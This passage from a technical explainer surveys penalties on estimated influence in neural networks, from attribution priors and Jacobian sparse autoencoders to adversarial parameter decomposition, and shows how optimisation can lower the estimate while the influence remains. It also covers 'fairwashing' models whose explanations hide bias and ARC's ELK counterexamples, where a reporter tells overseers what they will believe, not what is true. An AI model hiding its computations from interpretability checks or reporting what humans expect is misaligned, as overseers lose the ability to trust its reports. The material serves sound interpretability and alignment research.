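In the two-unit example, with a baseline of 0 for A, half of the random points give a score of 2 and the other half give 8, so the average is 5, the true size of the effect. But if the penalty squares each score, its average is (4 + 64) / 2 = 34 rather than 5² = 25. The squared penalty is therefore too large even when averaged over many training steps, although the scores themselves average to the correct value. Using more points per step reduces this error, and Erion and colleagues used 10 and 100 in two of their experiments.

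They call a penalty on such scores an attribution prior, and they used it to express more general preferences than a list of forbidden inputs:

- **Similar scores for related genes.** This improved predictions of how leukaemia patients' cells respond to drugs. Applying the same penalty to plain gradients did not significantly improve on an ordinary network, and neither did using expected gradients with a random network of gene relationships.
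- **A few high scores and many low ones.** With only 100 training patients, this gave more accurate predictions of ten-year survival than penalties on weights or plain gradients did.
- **Similar scores for neighbouring pixels.** On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, this more than doubled accuracy on very noisy images but lowered accuracy on clean ones from 93% to 85%. With a weaker penalty, clean accuracy was 92.5%, but the advantage on noisy images was small.

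For the pixel penalty, they first divided the scores by their standard deviation. Otherwise training could have lowered the penalty by shrinking every score without changing the predictions (discussed below).

### Avoiding the second differentiation

*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2020) replaced gradients with contextual decomposition, which splits every layer's activations into a part that comes from a chosen group of inputs and a part that comes from everything else. At the output, the first part is the group's estimated influence. The calculation runs forward through the network, so training can use ordinary backpropagation. Contextual decomposition can also score several inputs together, whereas an input gradient scores each one separately.

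Rieger and colleagues compared this penalty with the other two on Decoy MNIST and on a version of MNIST in which each digit has its own colour. In the second test, they inverted the colours after training. Guessing would give 10% accuracy on that test.

| Penalty | Accuracy, grey squares | Accuracy, inverted colours | Seconds per epoch, grey squares | Memory (GB), grey squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
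| None | 60.1% | 0.2% | 4.7 | 0.027 |
| Input gradients | 99.0% | 0.2% | 11.2 | 0.046 |
| Expected gradients | 97.8% | 10.0% | 17.8 | 0.046 |
| Contextual decomposition | 97.2% | 31.0% | 17.1 | 0.068 |

All three penalties worked when the misleading signal was in a known place. Colour is harder to penalise because it covers the same pixels as the digit. Here, Rieger and colleagues penalised the influence of single pixels, which carry colour but not shape. Only contextual decomposition helped, and the network's accuracy was still poor. Expected gradients reached 10% accuracy only by making the network give the same answer for every image.

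They also argue that even the simplest gradient penalty more than doubles the memory needed for training, while contextual decomposition adds only a small constant amount. Their measurements on this small network don't support either claim. The input-gradient penalty used 1.7 times as much memory as ordinary training, and contextual decomposition used 2.5 times as much, though they note that these ratios depend on the network and the batch size.

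In a more realistic test, Rieger and colleagues trained a network to recognise skin cancer. About half of the benign images contained coloured patches, and none of the cancerous ones did. On test images without patches, contextual decomposition raised the AUC, a measure of how well the network separates the two classes, from 0.87 to 0.89. Leaving the images with patches out of the training set gave 0.88. The input-gradient penalty lowered the AUC to 0.75, but memory limits had prevented them from trying many settings for it.

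The networks with and without the penalty had both also learned to use rulers, which appear more often next to cancerous lesions. Someone has to specify which inputs this kind of penalty applies to, so it can't remove influences that nobody has identified.

Rieger and colleagues left expected gradients out of the skin cancer test because they found it too slow and memory-intensive. Erion and colleagues dispute this in a later version of their paper. When they trained the whole network, both gradient penalties were faster than contextual decomposition and used less memory. Contextual decomposition's earlier speed advantage came from training only the last layers and computing the outputs of the preceding layers in advance. Contextual decomposition also needs a separate forward pass for each group of inputs, so it is impractical for scoring thousands of pixels one by one.

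### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

These early penalties mostly concerned a network's inputs, but later work has also used penalties to make the connections between internal features sparser. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) point out that interpretable features aren't enough if each one depends on thousands of others. They compare this to a Python function with 32,000 arguments, which would be nearly impossible to understand even if every argument had a clear name.

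Their method trains one sparse autoencoder on the input of an MLP and another on its output. Each keeps only the *k* most active features per token, and *k* is 32 in most experiments. The Jacobian *J* contains the derivative of each output feature with respect to each input feature. If **x** and **y** are the MLP's input and output, and **x̂** and **ŷ** are their reconstructions, the loss is

loss = error of **x̂** + error of **ŷ** + (*λ* / *k*²) × sum over all *i* and *j* of |*J*ᵢⱼ|

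The sum of absolute values suits sparsity better than a sum of squares. Two derivatives of 0.5 have the same sum of absolute values as one derivative of 1 and one of 0, but a smaller sum of squares, so squaring would favour many weak connections over a few strong ones.

Farnik and colleagues train only the autoencoders and keep the language model fixed. The penalty therefore changes which features the autoencoders use to describe the model's computation, but not the computation itself. The aim is to find features with few connections between them.

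Computing the whole Jacobian would be impractical. With typical values of 1,000 tokens per batch and 32,000 features in each autoencoder, it has

1,000 × 32,000 × 32,000 ≈ 1 trillion entries

But only 32 features in each autoencoder are active on a given token. Farnik and colleagues count only connections between active features, which leaves 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries per token, about a million times fewer. The function they differentiate includes the step that selects the most active features, so all other entries are exactly zero.

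Automatic differentiation would still take 32 backward passes to compute these entries. Farnik and colleagues instead derived a formula for them:

*J*ᵢⱼ = sum over MLP neurons *n* of (**e**ᵢ · **o**ₙ) × *φ*′(*z*ₙ) × (**r**ₙ · **d**ⱼ)

Here **d**ⱼ is the direction of the input feature, **r**ₙ and **o**ₙ are the neuron's input and output weights, and **e**ᵢ contains the weights that the second autoencoder uses to compute the output feature. *φ*′(*z*ₙ) is the slope of the neuron's activation function. If the three factors for a neuron are 3, 0.5 and 2, the neuron adds 3 to the derivative. The formula needs only three matrix multiplications. It contains the derivatives explicitly, so it can be differentiated during training like any other part of the loss.

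Training a pair of these autoencoders on 100 million tokens from Pythia-70M took 72 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 33 minutes for a single standard autoencoder. Two standard autoencoders would take about 66 minutes, so the penalty added about 9% to the training time.

### How sparse the connections became

Farnik and colleagues tested the method on single layers of Pythia models with 70 million to 410 million parameters. The new autoencoders had far fewer large derivatives between their features than standard autoencoders did. In Pythia-410M, a *λ* of about 0.5 gave much sparser connections with only slightly worse reconstructions. The features were about as interpretable as those of standard autoencoders, according to automated scores. With *λ* above 1, the reconstructions got clearly worse, mostly those of the MLP's output.

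As a control, Farnik and colleagues repeated the experiment on a transformer with random weights. The control matters because earlier research had found that standard autoencoders get similar interpretability scores on trained and random transformers. The Jacobian was sparser in the trained model than in the random one for both types of autoencoder, and the penalty also produced a larger relative improvement in the trained model. The sparsity therefore at least partly reflects what the model learned, though they describe this finding as preliminary.

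They also checked whether the derivatives predict the effects of larger changes. In Pythia-410M, they subtracted 1 from an input feature's activation (the median is 2.5) and measured the change in an output feature. In 97.7% of 10 million pairs of active features, the change was almost exactly what the derivative predicted.

Most of the remaining pairs had a derivative near zero but a large change. Farnik and colleagues examined these cases more closely in Pythia-70M, where such pairs made up 2.1% of the total, or roughly 21 of the 1,024 on each token. The output feature's activation typically stayed flat up to a threshold and then dropped to zero.

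The 97.7% figure may overstate how reliably the derivatives find strong connections. The penalty pushes most derivatives towards zero, and it is easy to correctly predict almost no change for a pair with almost no connection. Suppose 10 of every 100 pairs had a large effect, and the derivatives were wrong only for 2 of those 10. They would be right for 98% of all pairs but miss a fifth of the strong connections. Farnik and colleagues don't report what share of the large effects the derivatives missed.

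The method covers one MLP at a time, so it can't trace influence through attention or across several layers. It was also built for the kind of MLP used in GPT-2, while most recent language models use a different design. Farnik and colleagues expect the method to be fairly easy to adapt.

### Limiting the connections themselves

An alternative is to remove most of the network's weights during training. If the weight between two units is zero, the first unit has no direct influence on the second on any input, however much the first unit changes. This doesn't depend on a gradient or an estimate. The first unit may still influence the second through other units.

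In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers this way at OpenAI. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They started with all weights in use and usually reduced the number gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 weights remained. This method changes the language model itself, unlike Jacobian sparse autoencoders.

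They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they learned masks that kept as few units as possible, and they replaced the other units' activations with averages. The resulting circuits had about 16 times fewer connections than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. Part of this difference comes from how they counted connections. They removed units rather than individual connections, so every nonzero weight between the remaining units counted, and in an ordinary model nearly all of those weights are nonzero.

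The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. In another circuit, which counts nested brackets, the model averages a signal over all earlier tokens. Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would dilute this signal and cause mistakes. This happened in both the full sparse model and ordinary models with similar capabilities. A successful prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence for a circuit than the circuit's size.

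The main disadvantage is that sparse models are less capable. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model's predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues could not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models with the same capability, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable ones.

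Gao and colleagues therefore also tried to use sparse models to explain existing ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an ordinary model and back. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated that change through a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar test on a second task had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

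The later study *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights instead of circuits. It found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models. For models that have already been trained, parameter decomposition splits the weights into simpler pieces (discussed below).

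## Why optimisation can lower the estimate and leave the influence in place

Training can lower a penalty on estimated influence by reducing the influence or by changing the network so that the estimate no longer detects it. If the influence helps with the task, reducing it raises the task loss, but hiding it from the estimate may not, so hiding it can give a lower total loss.

### Derivatives that miss a large effect

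In the two-unit example, B = ReLU(A − 1). When A is 0, the derivative of B with respect to A is zero, yet moving A to 2 changes B by 1. To see how training could respond, we can make the weight and the threshold adjustable:

B = ReLU(*w*A − *θ*)

With *w* = 1 and *θ* between 0 and 2, moving A from 0 to 2 changes B by 2 − *θ*. Raising *θ* from 1 to 2 would remove this effect. But at A = 0, the derivative of B with respect to A is zero for every weight and every positive threshold. A penalty on that derivative is already zero, so training gets no signal to change *w* or *θ*.

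Averaging derivatives along the path, as expected gradients do, corrects the estimate but doesn't train the threshold *θ*. At any point between 0 and 2, the derivative is 1 if the point is above *θ* and 0 otherwise. A slight change in *θ* almost never changes the derivative, so backpropagation computes a gradient of zero for *θ*. Penalising the measured change, ReLU(2 − *θ*) − ReLU(0 − *θ*), gives *θ* a gradient of −1, so training raises the threshold.

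With a smooth function, the penalty does provide a signal, but it can point the wrong way. Suppose B is a logistic function of A with steepness *k*, and A is always 0 or 2 in the training data:

B = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*k*(A − 1)))

| *k* | Derivative at A = 0 and at A = 2 | Change in B when A moves from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.210 | 0.762 |
| 5 | 0.033 | 0.987 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.9999 |

If *k* starts at 2, the penalty increases it, because a steeper curve is flatter at both ends. If the task requires B to distinguish the two inputs, the task loss also increases *k*. The derivative falls by a factor of more than 400 while the real effect grows. Ross and colleagues use log-probabilities, which prevents this at the output of a confident classifier but not in a saturated unit inside the network.

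In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) argue that penalties on local explanations work only if training also smooths the model strongly, which makes it less accurate. They instead treat the task as a robustness problem. A person marks the irrelevant inputs, and training changes those inputs by finite amounts and requires the prediction to stay the same. This improved on earlier methods, and combining it with one of them worked best. In the example, this approach would compare B at A = 0 with B at A = 2 and detect the full change. It can still miss the effects of changes that training doesn't try.

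### Rescaling a unit

A network can also shrink a derivative without changing what it computes. In the two-unit example, multiply A's activation by *c* and divide its outgoing weights by *c*:

B = ReLU(A / *c* − 1)

*y* = 3B + A / *c*

| | *c* = 1 | *c* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean value of A | 2 | 20 |
| Derivative of *y* with respect to A | 4 | 0.4 |
| Squared derivative | 16 | 0.16 |
| Attribution patching estimate for setting A to 0 | −8 | −8 |
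| True effect of setting A to 0 | −5 | −5 |

Multiplying A by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cuts the penalty on the squared derivative by 99% and leaves every output the same. If A is the output of a ReLU, training can do this just by changing weights, because ReLU(*cx*) = *c* × ReLU(*x*) for any positive *c*. In MLPs that multiply two signals, as in most recent language models, scaling up one of the signals has the same result. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, limits how far this rescaling can go.

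This kind of rescaling doesn't change the attribution patching estimate, because the change in activation grows by the same factor as the gradient shrinks. It also can't lower a penalty on gradients with respect to a network's inputs, since training can't rescale the inputs. A penalty on derivatives between learned features, as in Jacobian sparse autoencoders, needs a safeguard, such as fixing the length of each feature's direction.

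The output has a scale too. Dividing all of a classifier's logits by 10 leaves its choice of class unchanged but makes every influence on the logits ten times smaller. Erion and colleagues divided their pixel scores by the standard deviation for this reason.

### Influence that the estimate doesn't sample

Even exact measurements can miss influence if they cover only some routes, inputs or combinations of units.

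A penalty on the direct connection between two units can move the influence to an indirect route. In the earlier example where C copies A, moving A from 2 to 0 changes B by −2 through the direct connection and by −3 in total. Suppose B = ReLU(*w*₁A + *w*₂C − 1) and both weights start at 1. The penalty could move *w*₁ to 0 and *w*₂ to 2. The direct effect would then be zero, but B would have the same value as before on every input, and the total effect would still be −3.

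**Inputs.** Suppose B = G × A, where G is a unit that is 0 on every input where the penalty applies and 1 on all others. The derivative of B with respect to A is G, so the penalty is zero. Ablating A on the penalised inputs also has no effect on B. On any other input, moving A from 0 to 2 raises B by 2. Training can produce a unit like G if something in the inputs distinguishes the two groups.

Training can lower a penalty on the exact effects of single units by making the units redundant. If *y* = *p*, adding a copy *q* so that *y* = min(1, *p* + *q*), as in the earlier example, lowers the penalty to zero, but the joint effect of the two units is still −1.

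### Which of these happen in trained networks

The calculations prove that each cause is possible, but not that ordinary training produces it. The evidence from trained networks varies:

| Cause | Evidence from trained networks |
|---|---|
| Small derivative, large effect | Observed by Farnik and colleagues in about 2% of active feature pairs in Pythia-70M, after training with a derivative penalty |
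| Rescaling | Researchers guard against it, but no published measurement identified |
| Routes or inputs outside the estimate | Indirect evidence from transcoders that failed outside their training set-up |
| Combinations outside the estimate | Observed in parameter decompositions trained with random ablations |

Farnik and colleagues don't show that their penalty caused the discrepancies they found. The transcoder result comes from Bushnaq and colleagues, who trained transcoders to replace all four MLPs of a small language model at once. In the first set-up, each transcoder read the original model's activations. In the second, it read activations that included the errors of earlier transcoders. Transcoders trained in the first set-up raised the model's loss by 0.18 at best when tested in the same set-up, and by about 2.9–3.5 when tested in the second. Those trained in the second raised it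 by 0.32 at best when tested in the same set-up, and by about 1.6–2.2 when tested in the first.

Transcoders that reproduced each MLP's computation would have done about equally well in both set-ups. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors. The training loss measured accuracy rather than influence, but the experiment shows how training can produce something that passes a test without having the property the test is supposed to measure.

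People can also deliberately make the estimate differ from the influence. The review *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes models built to produce pleasing explanations that reveal little about how the models work. A designer can use such a model to hide a bias instead of removing it, which researchers call "fairwashing". These cases show that people can find networks with misleading explanations when they search for them, but they are weaker evidence about what an ordinary penalty would do.

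### Learning which parts of the weights matter

Parameter decomposition is the most fully developed example of training with a loss that rewards low estimates of influence. The training leaves the original network unchanged and adjusts only how the method divides the network's weights into parts. Researchers have tested whether the parts with low estimates actually have little influence.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents:

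*W* ≈ **u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + **u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent reads the activation along one direction, **v**, and writes the result along another, **u**. The method can use more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can separate computations that share neurons. The aim is for the network to need only a few subcomponents on any one input.

An earlier version of the method used gradients to estimate which parts mattered. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) drops this approach, partly because gradient attributions are often poor approximations of causal importance. Instead, it trains a causal importance function, which uses a very small network for each subcomponent to predict a value *g* between 0 and 1 on each input. A value of 0 means that removing any amount of the subcomponent should leave the output unchanged, and a value of 1 means that all of it is needed to preserve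 the output.

To test these predictions, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a random mask:

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *r*

Here *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. If *g* is 1, the mask is always 1. If *g* is 0.6, the mask lies between 0.6 and 1, and if *g* is 0, it can take any value from 0 to 1. The training loss is then a weighted sum of three main terms:

- the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents
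- the difference between the original output and the output with masks
- the sum of *g*ᵖ over all subcomponents, where *p* is a positive constant

Without the third term, a trivial solution would be to set *g* to 1 for every subcomponent on every input, so that no ablation took place and the output always matched. The third term, the importance-minimality loss, penalises this. The second term keeps the values from all falling to zero. The estimates can therefore fall as far as the ablations tested in training allow, and their accuracy depends on which ablations those are.

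### Why the ablations are partial

Removing everything unimportant at once would be too weak a test. Suppose a network computes *y* = 2*x* and has three training inputs. We could divide its weight of 2 into four pieces:

2 = 2 + 2 + 2 − 4

For each training input, we could mark a different one of the three 2s as important and everything else as unimportant. Removing all the unimportant pieces would leave a weight of 2 and the correct output every time, but the division is arbitrary and we learn nothing about the network from it. Partial ablations reveal the problem, because leaving half of another 2 makes the weight 3 and the output wrong.

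Bushnaq and colleagues describe a general version, in which a decomposition consists of one made-up piece for each training example. This amounts to a lookup table and wouldn't work on new inputs. They therefore require the output to stay the same when the unimportant pieces are partially ablated in any combination. If it does, explanations of different inputs can be combined, because adding the pieces needed for one input doesn't change the output on another.

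SPD worked well on small networks whose mechanisms were already known. In four networks that compressed 5 features into 2 dimensions or 40 into 10, it recovered the directions of the relevant weights almost perfectly and their lengths to within about 3%. The earlier gradient-based method made the weights about 10% too small in the two simpler networks and failed to find the mechanisms in those with an extra middle layer.

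However, the estimates depended on the weight of the importance penalty. In a network that approximates 100 functions with 50 neurons, a weak penalty left several subcomponents marked as important for a single function. When the penalty was too strong, the importance values of subcomponents that the network needed fell far below 1, so the estimates were too low. In this case, the output error also rose, which made the problem detectable.

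### Choosing ablations adversarially

Random ablations can miss rare combinations that do great damage. Suppose 100 subcomponents all have an importance value of 0. Half add 0.1 to a logit and the other half subtract 0.1, so their contributions cancel. With random masks, the logit typically changes by about 0.29. Keeping all the positive contributions and removing all the negative ones changes it by 5, but random sampling is extremely unlikely to produce this combination.

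Bushnaq and colleagues found that this was a practical problem when they moved from small artificial networks to language models. In decompositions trained only with random ablations, an adversarial search could find masks that made the output worse than random guessing, even though the masks affected only subcomponents that the method had marked as at least partly unimportant. Optimisation had lowered the importance values of these subcomponents, but their joint influence was still large.

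Their new method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), adds a loss for the worst masks it can find:

1. Predict the importance values and start with some values of *r*.
2. Adjust *r* by gradient ascent to make the masked output differ as much as possible from the original.
3. Train the subcomponents and the importance function to reduce that difference.

The method still gives equal weight to random ablations, which prevent training from stalling early on and from improving the worst case at the expense of average performance. To save computation, it carries the values of *r* over from one training step to the next and updates them only three times per step. Training could in principle trap this adversary in a poor solution, which would make the decomposition look more robust than it is. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore evaluate the decomposition with an adversary that starts from scratch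 and makes more updates.

VPD was applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition covers the 28 million parameters outside the embeddings. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use after training, and an average of 205 had an importance value above zero at each token position.

As a control, Bushnaq and colleagues trained an otherwise identical decomposition without the adversarial loss. The version with the adversarial loss preserved the model's predictions much better, especially when *r* was close to 0 and the masks therefore removed nearly everything the method had marked as unimportant. This is direct evidence that the choice of ablations affects whether low estimates are correct. But the comparison used one small model and one control run, and they published the result only as a plot.

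### A circuit that passes one test and fails another

The choice of ablations also changed which parts seemed to matter on a single prompt. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing bracket with probability 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues first searched for the fewest subcomponents that could make this prediction when the importance values served as masks. They found a graph with only 14 subcomponents, which predicted the bracket correctly in that test but failed completely under adversarial masks. For the similar prediction after "< u", a search that included adversarial ablations kept 162 subcomponents.

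The small graph did contain parts with real influence. Ablating two of its MLP subcomponents separately in the original model lowered the bracket's probability to 0.158 and 0.243, and ablating both together lowered it to 0.046. But the graph wrongly implied that everything outside it was irrelevant.

Bushnaq and colleagues think this casts doubt on most other methods for finding circuits, which use random or fixed ablations rather than adversarial ones. The doubt is reasonable when a researcher claims that the units outside a circuit have no influence. It applies less to the narrower claim that a circuit is enough under one specified ablation, which was true of the 14-subcomponent graph.

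### How much influence remains

Even with adversarial training, the subcomponents that VPD marks as unimportant affect the output. The next table gives the model's loss under different masks. The last column shows how much of its original training the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Weights used | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
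| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

Removing every subcomponent with an importance value of exactly 0 raised the loss from 2.72 to 2.94. This ablation wasn't adversarial, so the remaining influence can't come only from unusual combinations.

The adversary can do far more damage. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. For comparison, giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most about 10.8.

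Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this but argue that requiring perfect robustness would be too strict. In a network with superposition, circuits that are inactive on an input may still add small amounts of noise to the output. If the noise is random, it mostly cancels, like the 100 contributions of 0.1 and −0.1 above. An unrestricted adversary could keep only the positive noise and make these circuits seem important, although they normally have almost no effect.

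In the evaluation, the adversary therefore has to use the same *r* for each subcomponent on every text in a batch. This makes it harder to exploit noise specific to one text, and favours masks that reveal a systematic fault. It is still unclear how robust a decomposition needs to be, but Bushnaq and colleagues suggest judging it by the ablations and edits researchers would realistically make.

One such edit gives some evidence that the estimates are useful. The researchers changed the direction that a single subcomponent writes to, so that the model would complete emoticons with an "o", as in a surprised face. The edit worked, but standard fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects. The researchers had also chosen this task because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with emoticons.

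The subcomponents vary between runs. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different random seeds, the average similarity between the closest matching directions was about 0.5. Identical directions would score 1, and untrained directions scored about 0.13. They suggest that several equally good decompositions may exist. If so, an importance value describes a subcomponent of one decomposition, and another run may not contain that subcomponent.

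### When low dependence is the wrong goal

The problems so far come from estimates that miss some of the real influence. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, raises an objection that would apply even if the estimates were perfect. A component that depends little on the rest of a network may not be the one researchers want.

The objection comes from work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report the information it holds internally. In ARC's main example, a *predictor* forecasts what a camera in a vault will show. A second network, the *reporter*, reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as whether a diamond is still there. Researchers want the reporter to be a direct translator, which reports the predictor's information about the vault. Training might instead produce a human simulator, which gives the answer a person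 watching the camera would believe.

A simplified version has two relevant activations, one for whether the picture shows the diamond and one for whether a thief has hacked the camera and taken it:

| Picture shows diamond | Camera hacked | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| No | No | "No" | "No" |
| Yes | Yes | "Yes" | "No" |

If the training data contain only the first two cases, both reporters get every answer right. The simulator would need information about what the camera shows, while the translator might rely on earlier steps in the predictor's computation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and several entrants in its prize contest therefore considered penalising a reporter for what it depends on. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample to each version of this penalty.

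**The reporter selects which activations to use.** In the table, the simulator needs one activation and the translator needs both. A penalty on the number of activations is therefore lower for the simulator, even though the count measures dependence perfectly. ARC argues more generally that predicting what a person will believe sometimes takes fewer activations than working out what is true.

Penalising dependence on later ("downstream") activations runs into a similar problem. Suppose the predictor first works out that the thief will play a recording of the diamond to the camera, and only later whether the theft succeeds. The early activations are enough to predict what a person will believe, but not what happened to the diamond. A related proposal penalises a reporter if another network can reconstruct the camera's picture from the activations the reporter uses. ARC similarly objects that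 the set of activations with the lowest penalty may still reveal what the person will believe.

Requiring the reporter to use a small fixed set of activations could work if the predictor always stored the same kind of fact in the same place. But a predictor might keep a list of statements in its own internal language, and where it stores a fact could then depend on what else it detected and in what order. A reporter limited to a few fixed activations might be unable to answer most questions, and letting it search for the right activations brings back the first counterexample.

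**The reporter sees a random set.** If some random sets contain enough information for translation but not for simulation, training many reporters might produce at least a few honest ones. In the table, no such set exists, because every set that allows translation contains both activations and so also allows simulation. ARC argues that whenever simulation needs far fewer activations than translation, a random set that allows translation can also be very likely to allow simulation. More elaborate ways of choosing the sets might help somewhat, but the same counterexamples apply.

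Penalising or rewarding the reporter's sensitivity doesn't solve the problem either. One proposal penalises reporters whose answers change a lot when the predictor's activations change only a little. But if the predictor stores statements as sentences, inserting the word "not" is a small change that should reverse the answer, so an honest reporter may be penalised more than a dishonest one. Rewarding sensitivity fails because a reporter could use the activations as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities a person would consider. Its answers would then depend strongly on the activations without reporting what they mean.

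A more promising reply is to compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it, keeping what is needed to answer questions and discarding what would reveal a person's beliefs. ARC's counterexample is a compressor that simulates a person and encodes only the distinctions that matter to that person. ARC admits that this simulation may take too much computation to be feasible, and that compression seems to make dishonest reporting harder. Another proposal is to change the predictor's state just enough to change one of the reporter's answers, rerun the later steps, and see how the other answers change.

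The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) counterexamples are hypothetical predictors and reporters, not trained networks. They show that low dependence doesn't guarantee an honest reporter, but they don't show how often training would produce a dishonest one. The objection is also weaker when researchers already know which input a network shouldn't use, as in Ross and colleagues' experiments with grey squares. The goal in those cases is to remove that input's influence, whereas in ARC's problem low dependence is only a stand-in for honesty.
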